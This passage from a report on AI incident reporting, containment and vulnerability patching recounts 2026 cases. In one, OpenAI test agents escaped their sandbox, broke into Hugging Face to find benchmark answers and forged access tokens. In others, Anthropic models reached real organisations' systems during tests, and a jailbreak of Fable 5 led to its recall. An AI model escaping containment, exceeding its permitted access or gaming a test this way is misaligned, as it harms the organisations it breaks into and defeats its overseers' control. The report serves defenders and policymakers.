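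Suppose the software is built on another company's general-purpose model, and on March 13 the provider tells that company about the death. If the company has signed the code and its model poses systemic risk, it has until March 23 to report. The AI Office and the national authority may then have separate reports of the same death, which they should link so that it is counted only once.

The American laws wouldn't normally cover this death even if it had happened in California or New York. California's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event of certain kinds. An ordinary wrong rating also doesn't count as a loss of control over the model.

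The example assumes the software is not legally a medical device, but much triage software probably is. For a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only on breaches of fundamental rights, and the provider reports the death under the EU's medical-device rules. Those rules also allow ten days for a death, so the deadline would be the same, but the report might go to a different authority. The provider should settle which rules apply before it sells the product, because ten days is a short time to get legal advice and investigate a death.

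### Evidence and investigation

The hospital should save the software's version number, its settings, the data it received about the patient, the rating it gave and when each staff member saw that rating. Without those viewing times, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the software or had already reached the same conclusion. The hospital should also copy the logs before any routine deletion.

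After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The draft guidance's examples of such changes include updating software, overwriting training data and editing logs.

This rule can seem to conflict with protecting the next patient. The hospital can avoid most of the conflict by switching to manual triage, which protects patients without changing the software. The provider can keep an exact copy of the faulty version, tell the authority what it plans to change, and then release the fix.

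### Who else to warn

Article 73 requires the provider to report to regulators, who must pass the report on to the Commission. It does not specifically require the provider to warn its other customers, though corrective action will often involve doing so. Other hospitals using the software need to know which versions are affected, what kind of patient it misses and what to do until the provider corrects it. They don't need the dead man's name or records. A short warning on March 7 that the cause is still uncertain would help them more than a complete explanation in April.

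If an attacker caused the failure, the hospital may have other reports to make. Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law, essential organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. Since September 11, 2026, makers of digital products have also had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. An organisation can save time by keeping one factual record and drawing every report from it.

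### When a stranger has modified the model

Article 73's reporting duty can still apply when someone unknown has altered an open-weight model, because it falls on the provider of the finished system. If a company builds triage software on a derivative model from an anonymous account, the company is the provider and must report. If a hospital's own staff download the model and build the software, the hospital becomes the provider, because the Act covers systems that an organisation develops and puts into service for its own use. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

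If the provider that sold the hospital the software has since disappeared, its duties pass to the hospital. The draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours, so a hospital that wrote to its provider on March 6 and heard nothing should prepare to file the report itself. The hospital can describe what happened to the patient, though it may be unable to explain what went wrong inside the model.

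The reporting gap is much larger for deliberate misuse. Suppose a criminal uses a modified model to write software that shuts down the hospital's computers. The criminal's tool is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 does not require a report. The hospital reports a cyberattack, but it probably does not know that AI was involved, let alone which model. Whoever removed the model's refusals does not normally become its legal provider. Under Commission guidelines, that takes a modification using more than a third of the original training computation, and removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that. The original developer may have a duty to report under Article 55, but it has no logs from the criminal's machine and may never hear of the attack.

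The California and New York duties also fall on developers, so they have the same weakness. But California also requires its Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so victims and researchers can send it evidence. Cybersecurity regulators could narrow the gap further by asking on their forms whether investigators recovered an AI model and, if so, what the hashes of its files are. A repository could then check whether it hosts the same model or a close relative.

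### Incidents that surface months later

Every deadline in the table depends on somebody noticing the incident. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how long that can take. On July 30, the company announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had looked for such incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one involving Hugging Face.

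Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its AI had gained access to a real organisation's systems, four of them affecting the same organisation. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April (Willison, 2026). Two of the three organisations had not known of the access until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Xinhua also reported that Anthropic had promptly notified the affected organisations, but The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reported that Anthropic had not yet contacted one of them.

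The first review was incomplete. To work quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant records, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and said it had notified all affected parties.

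Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have missed many similar cases, though the reviewer was one of its own models. The count of four excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute found in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5 and reported on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

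A company that wants to avoid such delays should list all the places where it keeps records, since even a good search will miss incidents in records it doesn't cover. It should repeat the search whenever another company discloses a new kind of failure. It also needs to keep its records long enough to search them later. Anthropic could look back to January because the tests had left searchable transcripts.

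Reporting laws give companies little reason to look for incidents, because the reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of one. Regulators can counter this by requiring routine monitoring and by asking companies when each incident happened as well as when they found it.

### Disputes over the threshold

It is unclear whether the AI Act covered these events. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches the internet by mistake fits neither category well. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cases raised this question. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents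 may not be.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no formal report about another incident, in which its agents had used RubyGems, an online repository of software packages. Independent security researchers made that incident public and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI responded that the agents had done harmless tasks on RubyGems and that it could not confirm the allegation.

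It is unclear whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a German website. On September 7, a Commission spokesman discussing that case said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report.

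Companies have some reason to report doubtful cases. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code does not require companies to report near misses, but it expects them to consider these when they reassess risks. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. If the Commission publishes its conclusions, other companies will have a much better idea of where the reporting threshold lies.

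### What incident databases count

Reports to regulators are mostly confidential, so researchers and journalists often rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors decide what to include and group reports of the same event. Most entries are based on news articles. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify news stories, which lets it cover far more of them but can lead to classification errors that a human editor might catch.

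The OECD has also published a common reporting framework so that different countries' records can be compared. It has 29 items, seven of them compulsory, covering details such as what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was, which industry was involved and what the AI system was doing. The Commission aims to align its draft guidance with the OECD's work where possible, but the definitions differ. For instance, the OECD counts harm to communities, which Article 3(49) does not mention. Combining records collected under the two definitions would therefore mix different kinds of event.

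A database that relies on news reports contains what journalists notice. It is likely to include a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but may miss software that quietly gives hundreds of patients slightly too low a priority. It can also easily miss events in countries with little press coverage or in languages the editors don't read.

The number of entries can therefore rise while harm falls. Suppose AI causes 1,000 serious injuries in one year and a database records 10% of them, giving 100 entries. The next year there are 900 injuries, but journalists take more interest, so the database records 20%, or 180. The count has risen by 80% although injuries have fallen by 10%. Even a real rise in injuries might mean only that more people were using AI, with each use no more dangerous than before.

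A useful database records when each event happened, when someone discovered it and when it became public, because disclosure dates alone can be misleading. Anthropic's four incidents all became public between July and September 2026, so a chart by disclosure date would show a cluster that summer, although one happened in January and another in April.

Databases are good for finding examples of what can go wrong, so a hospital choosing triage software should search them for incidents involving that type of product. A health authority that wants to learn whether such software is becoming safer would do better to pick a fixed group of hospitals and have doctors review a random sample of triage decisions every year, including decisions nobody complained about.

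## Containing an incident when the model can or cannot be withdrawn

A hospital that switches from AI to manual triage protects its next patients even before anyone files a report. Most AI incidents take more work to stop, and the options depend heavily on whether someone can still change the model or switch it off.

### The response sequence

Responders usually work through seven steps.

1. Detect the problem, through an automatic alert, a complaint or a call from an outside researcher.
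2. Assess what happened, whom it affects and whether it is still going on.
3. Contain it, so that it gets no worse.
4. Preserve the evidence, including logs, files and the exact version of the model.
5. Notify the people at risk, and the authorities within any legal deadline.
6. Repair the weakness behind the incident and restore the damaged systems.
7. Review the response and change whatever went badly.

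These steps overlap. A team often has to contain an attack before understanding it, and should copy the logs before wiping a machine.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The host searches its own logs for unusual use | Victims, repositories and security firms have to notice, because the developer sees nothing |
| Assess | The host reads what the user asked and looks for similar cases | Investigators work from the victim's records and may never learn which model the attacker used |
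| Contain | Restrict a function, roll back to an earlier version, suspend the model or ban accounts | Remove hosted copies, warn users and block the attack at its targets |
| Preserve evidence | Save the logs and the model version before changing anything | Save the victim's logs, and the hashes of any model files that turn up |
| Notify | Message every affected customer | Publish a warning and the signs of misuse, and message accounts that downloaded the model |
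| Repair | Add a filter or retrain the model, for everyone at once | Publish a corrected version, which users may ignore, and fix the systems under attack |
| Review | Test whether the same misuse still works | Check whether copies have reappeared and whether the targets are still vulnerable |

The host of a model should choose the narrowest measure that stops the harm. Banning an account affects only one customer, who may open another. Restricting a function, such as voice cloning, stops everyone who misuses it and leaves the rest of the model available. Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if the latest version introduced the problem. Suspending the whole model is the most reliable measure, but it disrupts honest users the most.

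A warning about an open-weight model helps if its users are the likely victims, for instance because the model has a backdoor, but not if they are the attackers. Suppose fraudsters use a model on their own computers to clone the voices of bank customers. A repository can delete its copy, but the fraudsters already have theirs. The bank can still stop the fraud, whichever model they use, by no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity.

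Security firms can also publish signs of misuse, such as file hashes, web addresses and patterns of behaviour, so that other targets know what to look for. Patterns of behaviour tend to stay useful longer than hashes or addresses. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through more than a hundred single-use addresses on an ordinary public website, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze. Blocking those addresses afterwards would have protected nobody. Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of the attack to rules for detecting suspicious behaviour that its customers could switch on.

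### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts of the July intrusion. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well models can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off many of its usual protections to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

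| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual network activity during an ExploitGym run; staff let the run continue |
| July 9, 02:28 | First agent action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents first extract secret data from a Hugging Face server |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
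| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that leads to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own test models were responsible |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
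| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when the language model it uses to sort security alerts connected several of them. By then, the agents had been inside for about two days. Of the recovered actions, 44% took place on Saturday, July 11. According to noze, several security tools had raised alerts, but these were not given high enough priority for anyone to connect them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

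According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in with a malicious dataset that made the company's processing servers run their commands. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses that allowed this, then removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected machines. About a third of the company's infrastructure had to be rebuilt from clean copies, according to Rob Lee, writing for SANS, a security training institute. The agents had left pieces of test code everywhere, and responders could not tell these from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder. Rebuilding was expensive, but it spared them from judging every suspicious file.

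Rebuilding a server doesn't keep out an attacker who still has a working password. Hugging Face therefore rotated its credentials, which means replacing passwords, keys and access tokens so that stolen copies stop working. It replaced those it knew the agents had touched, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace their access tokens. Rotation has to include any key that can create new credentials. The agents had obtained one of these and were using it to make valid tokens, so if Hugging Face had replaced only the stolen tokens, the agents could have made new ones and regained access.

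Hugging Face also checked whether the agents had changed anything it distributes. A single altered model or software package could have spread the attack to thousands of other companies, and the agents at one point had permission to change the company's source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the code, and the hashes of its published software matched the expected ones. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Anyone who had downloaded a signed model could check whether it had been altered, without relying on Hugging Face, by verifying the developer's signature again.

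The agents read less than their access would have allowed. According to Hugging Face's July 27 timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the test, though they also read some records of search queries. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary. According to OpenAI's later report, the agents also ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. These findings come from the two companies involved, though OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

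### A model the defender controls

Hugging Face had to read a log of about 17,600 events to find out what the agents had done. While the team was still working to stop the agents, it had retrieved much of the log from an outside server they were using as a base. Reading it all by hand would have taken days, so the team used AI.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, including Claude Opus and Fable according to noze, but they refused. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own machines. By Hugging Face's account, this took hours. It also kept the attackers' data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company.

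The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the credentials they had stolen. The team used GLM-5.2 to work out the scrambling method and then found four times as many. If it had replaced only the credentials from the first search, three-quarters of the stolen ones would still have worked.

Lee points out that a model analyzing logs from the attacking AI agents could easily reconstruct an attack that never happened, because the logs were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that resembled malware. Hugging Face reduced this risk by comparing the agents' logs with records from its own platform.

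Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before they need it, but it does not treat the refusals as an argument against filters on hosted models. The alternative is for providers to give vetted defenders a less restricted version, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the incident. Lee considers an exception process an inadequate fallback, and says the same conclusion appears in Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which he helped write.

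A large organisation should probably have both a vetted model from a provider and a model it runs on its own machines. The vetted model may be more capable, but the provider can withdraw it, and using it means sending stolen passwords to another company during a breach. The local model has neither problem. The disadvantage for everybody else is that an attacker can download the same model and get the same help.

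A security team can test its chosen model on the logs of an old or simulated attack. The team should know in advance which credentials the attacker took, so it can count how many the model finds and how many the model invents. The model needs to run on machines separate from the main network, because responders may have to cut that network off. The team should also run the checks for malicious files described earlier, since the model will read the company's most sensitive data. A small organisation that can't afford the hardware could arrange for a security firm to do this work and agree beforehand where the data will go.

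### How long it took to stop the agents

Hugging Face had to respond as if nobody could withdraw the model. On July 16, it suspected either a hosted model with its filters bypassed or an open-weight model with no filters. OpenAI had actually restricted the main model to internal use, the tightest release regime, and could have stopped it at any time if the company had understood what was happening.

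Hugging Face's measures protected the company, but the agents kept running. Between July 13 and July 19, they gained access to OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had missed several chances to step in. Its technical report describes an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an internal service failed, the company opened a security incident, made repairs and restarted the tests two days later. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance of this.

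When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI first thought it might be a victim. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI made the connection three days later, when it was investigating its own alert and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. It asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's investigation too. If Hugging Face had those details by July 16, sending them privately to the main AI companies that day might have identified the source sooner.

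Withdrawing a model took OpenAI days, even though the model had never left the company. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. By July 23 it had shut down the known work using this family of models and locked away the models' weights, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version that was still running. To withdraw a model faster, a developer needs an up-to-date list of every copy of the model and everything that uses it.

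OpenAI's account also became more accurate over time. The July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026), called the main model "pre-release". A week later, the company said it was a research prototype never meant for release. It also said the agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services, and it was still notifying service owners. The early alerts became public in August. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), METR and Redwood based their independent report on six days of investigation at OpenAI and covered roughly 700 agents. The report examined the models' behaviour, so it is not an outside audit of the damage at Hugging Face.

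OpenAI now plans to specify which model behaviours staff must escalate and who can decide to pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or restart. Such rules would have helped on June 27, when the person on call had to decide without them.

Other victims can't count on a developer to come forward, because a criminal who runs an AI agent to attack people has good reason to stay silent. Earlier in July, the security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out entirely on its own, according to Fortune (2026).

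### Withdrawing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic withdrew two models much faster in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order to bar foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Before midnight the company had announced that it was disabling both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported.

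Users lost Fable 5 for 19 days, but the company's other models stayed available, so most customers could continue with a weaker one. Partners were using Mythos 5 for the more specialised work of finding and fixing security flaws in software, and the order interrupted that work even though it was meant to protect computer systems. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, after two weeks, and others waited longer.

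It is less clear what the withdrawal prevented. The jailbreak that prompted the order had led Fable 5 to find some software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities and all of them could write the same code. Anyone who wanted that help could still get it from another model while Fable 5 was offline.

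The government's caution was reasonable. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. If the technique had unlocked those abilities, a few weeks of suspension would have been a minor harm by comparison. Officials may also have known more than they told the company. But the published evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, suggests that the bypass was minor. The government also let the model return once it had a better filter, so it accepted a narrower measure in the end. Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could perhaps have widened that block for a few weeks, though this would have led to more refusals.

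Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would score low on the first two. Developers have an interest in a scale that rarely leads to recalls, so governments should test this one on past cases before relying on it.

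The order also showed that Anthropic had no way to block foreign users without blocking everyone else. Mythos 5 could return in stages because its users were a small number of known organisations. A host that wants finer control has to build it before launch, for instance by verifying the customers who use the riskiest functions, though this reduces those customers' privacy somewhat.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by US lawmakers on July 23, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains. The bill's reporting requirement excludes events during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which its sponsors cite as an example. Developers also cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers,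 even if ordered to.

### What to rehearse and measure

Two simple measures are the time to detect, which runs from the start of the harm to its discovery, and the time to contain, which runs from discovery until the harm stops. At Hugging Face, the two totaled about 58 hours, from the first theft of data on July 11 to the last recorded action.

Times to detect and contain an incident depend heavily on the chosen start and end points. OpenAI's time to detect was just over eight days, counting from that first theft to the July 19 alert. But another alert had come 22 days earlier, on June 27, so the main delay was in understanding a warning the company already had. Its time to contain was five and a half hours if stopping the first runs counts as containment, and ten days if every copy of the model had to be shut off. A team should set its definitions before an incident and record the time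 between the first alert and the first decision to act on it.

A third measure is the share of affected parties reached. Suppose a host has to warn 2,000 customers that an attacker may have their access keys. It emails all of them, and the email reaches 1,900 (95%), but only 1,300 (65%) replace their keys within three days. The host can protect the rest by cancelling the old keys itself, though this will break some customers' software until they install new keys.

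For an open-weight model, the same calculation usually gives a much worse result. If a faulty model has been downloaded 50,000 times, 10,000 of them by accounts that the repository can contact, a direct warning covers at most 20% of downloads. It also misses anyone who got a copy from somebody else. When the danger comes from attackers who use the model, a better measure is the share of vulnerable targets that have fixed the weakness.

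Real incidents are too rare to give a team much practice, so it has to rehearse. A useful exercise for a company that hosts a model might run as follows:

- Start it on a Saturday night, with a few weak alerts that make sense only together.
- Tell the responders that their usual AI model refuses to help, so that they have to use the one on their own machines.
- Ask the person on call to stop a test copy of the model, and time how long it takes to find someone with the authority to approve this.
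- Switch off one function, then the whole service, and check that no copy is still running.
- Replace a set of test credentials and try the old ones.
- Send a warning to test accounts at several customers and count how many respond.
- Restore the service, and time that as well.

An organisation that uses AI but does not develop it can rehearse the loss of its main model by moving a day's work to another one. Some exercises should turn out to be false alarms, because staff who expect blame for an unnecessary shutdown will hesitate in a real incident. A team that has practised restarting quickly can stop a suspicious run early without losing much time if the suspicion proves wrong.

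## Protecting computer networks as attack tools spread

Responders can cut off an attacker who has broken into a network, but repairing the flaw, or vulnerability, that the attacker used also keeps out anyone else who might try it, whichever AI model they have. AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find, but repairing them still depends mostly on people.

Fixing a software flaw takes five steps. Someone finds a possible flaw, confirms that it is real and reports it to the maintainer, the person or company that looks after the code. The maintainer then writes a fix, called a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

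If AI tools find 1,000 flaws a week in a group of programs, but reviewers can confirm only 200 and maintainers can fix only 25, hiring more reviewers would just lengthen the maintainers' queue. Doubling the maintainers' output would double the number of fixes. Users who don't install a patch may then be in more danger than before, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

### Project Glasswing

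In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations the company's restricted Mythos Preview model so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had anything as capable. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Much of the internet relies on open-source code, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the status of the open-source findings as of May 22: 23,019 possible flaws, 1,587 confirmed, 530 reported and 75 patched. Each figure appears to be a subset of the one before. If so, reviewers confirmed 6.9% of the possible flaws, Anthropic reported a third of those, and maintainers patched 14% of the reported flaws, or 0.3% of the original total.

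The sequence is misleading because the first figure covers flaws of every severity, while the others cover only those the model rated high or critical. Aspen Digital's (2026) review of policy since Mythos describes all 1,587 as confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws, but reviewers agreed with that rating for only 1,094 of them. Counting only the severe flaws gives a better picture.

| Stage on May 22, 2026 | Flaws | Share of the previous stage |
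|---|---|---|
| The model rates the flaw high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of all 23,019 candidates |
| Reviewers have checked it | 1,752 | 28% |
| Reviewers find that it is real | 1,587 | 91% |
| Reviewers agree that it is high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |
| Anthropic has reported it | 530 | About a third; the 530 include some 175 that reviewers had not checked |
| The maintainer has patched it | 75 | 14% |

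Most candidates dropped out because nobody had checked them yet. Reviewers found few false alarms among those they did check. The worst delay came after reporting. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. By convention, finders publish a flaw's details about 90 days after discovering it, so if a maintainer can't act on a report in time, the published details may help attackers.

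Slowing down is also risky, because someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic also said that its 90-day window had barely begun in May, and that it probably missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

The queue has not cleared, even with more time. The May figures for all severities come from Anthropic's dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on November 2.

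| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9% of candidates) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Known to be patched | 97 (0.4%) | 629 (1.7%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, the flaws already reported would take nearly four years to clear. The actual time would be shorter, because some reports are mistaken and some flaws are too minor to fix. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports, so most of them are reading what they receive.

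Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for this. Skipping the check speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers, already the slowest part of the process, to identify the false alarms.

Companies can fix flaws much faster in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, businesses using its Claude Security tool, which uses a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

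### What outsiders could check

Most of these figures come from Anthropic. Six security firms it hired did most of the reviewing, so the reported share of real findings also depends on its contractors' judgment. Outsiders can check the patches and public advisories, and Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than the number of confirmed flaws.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger where it publishes a hash of each finding's details, then the details themselves once the disclosure window closes. Anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company hasn't changed the details since publishing the hash. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records.

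Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ledger with the dashboard in September. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed 202, along with 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. In 18 cases, the maintainer had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat these counts.

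In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the data "fishy" and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but less reason to leave out how it scored the severity of flaws that are already public, which Garrity also wanted to see.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

The time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack is now either zero or 80 days, depending on the method.

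The lower figure comes from Zero Day Clock, a website that groups flaws by the year in their catalogue number. In its *Methodology*, the median time until attackers use a flaw falls from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to zero for those from 2025 and 2026. Much of this fall could be an illusion. Suppose that, of the flaws from any given year that attackers ever use, they use a third on the first day, a third after one year and a third after three. The median for 2018 would be one year. For 2026, only the first-day attacks would have happened so far, so the median would be zero.

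The 2026 figure also rested on only 44 flaws when the site checked its numbers in May. Jericho (2026) points out in *Zero Day Clock* that records of attacks from the early years are poor, which may make attackers in those years seem slower than they were. StackHawk (2026), a security company that thinks the trend is real, accepts that incomplete data for recent years bias the result downwards.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, instead examined the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, however old they were. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. This method avoids most of the problem with recent years, but a surge in new flaws lowers the median by itself, and the number published had risen 45% in six months.

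Attackers had used 23% of those flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025. They used about 200 newly published flaws within 31 days, almost the same as in each of the two previous years. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found a sharper rise a year earlier, from 71 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers had used in 2024 to 146 in 2025. So attackers are probably getting faster, but the evidence doesn't show that the time they take has fallen from two years to nothing.

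Organisations seem to be fixing flaws more slowly. Aspen Digital puts the median time to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities at 43 days, up from 32. Organisations have most reason to fix these flaws, so others may well take longer. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a severe flaw has the same weakness as Zero Day Clock, because it presumably includes only finished patches, and in May most of the reported flaws had no patch.

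Faster patching can't stop attacks that happen before a patch is available. In March, the security firm Mandiant found that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In such cases, the main protection comes from measures that work without knowledge of the flaw, such as requiring a second login step, exposing fewer services to the internet, and reviewing logs.

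### Choosing what to fix first

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 new ones published. An organisation that can't fix everything therefore gains a lot from choosing the flaws that attackers are most likely to use.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out a way to do this in June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding order to civilian federal agencies, and CISA encourages others to follow it. It asks four questions about each flaw:

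- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw, so the organisation has to answer only the first. To do that, it needs an up-to-date list of its own equipment.

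Deadlines for fixing flaws range from three to 60 days, though the least urgent flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. A flaw that meets all four criteria must be fixed within three days, CyberScoop reported. The order replaces an older approach based on severity scores, which measure how bad a flaw could be but not whether anyone is likely to exploit it.

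Suppose a town's public website and its internal payroll server have flaws with the same severity score. Attackers are already using the website's flaw, with an automated program that gives them full control. Under CISA's rules, the town would have three days to fix it. Nobody outside can reach the payroll server directly, and no one has been seen attacking its flaw, so that repair can wait longer. If the town took the website offline, the deadline for fixing the website could change.

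For the most dangerous flaws, agencies must also check whether an attacker has already got in, because a patch rarely removes an intruder. In its guidance, CISA tells them to save the contents of the computer's memory before they patch, because switching the computer off erases it. CISA allows 72 hours for the whole process, including a written report.

In November 2026, CISA gave agencies three days, until November 27, to fix a flaw in Drupal, a program for running websites, according to The Hacker News (2026). Attackers were already using the flaw to take over sites.

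The list of known exploited flaws is probably the weakest of the four factors, because somebody has to notice an attack before a flaw can be listed. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attacks using 61 of the newly listed flaws on vulnerable computers it had set up as bait. CISA's list included only 12 of them. VulnCheck promotes its own list, but a defender can reasonably consult both. A flaw's absence from either list is not proof of safety.

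### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

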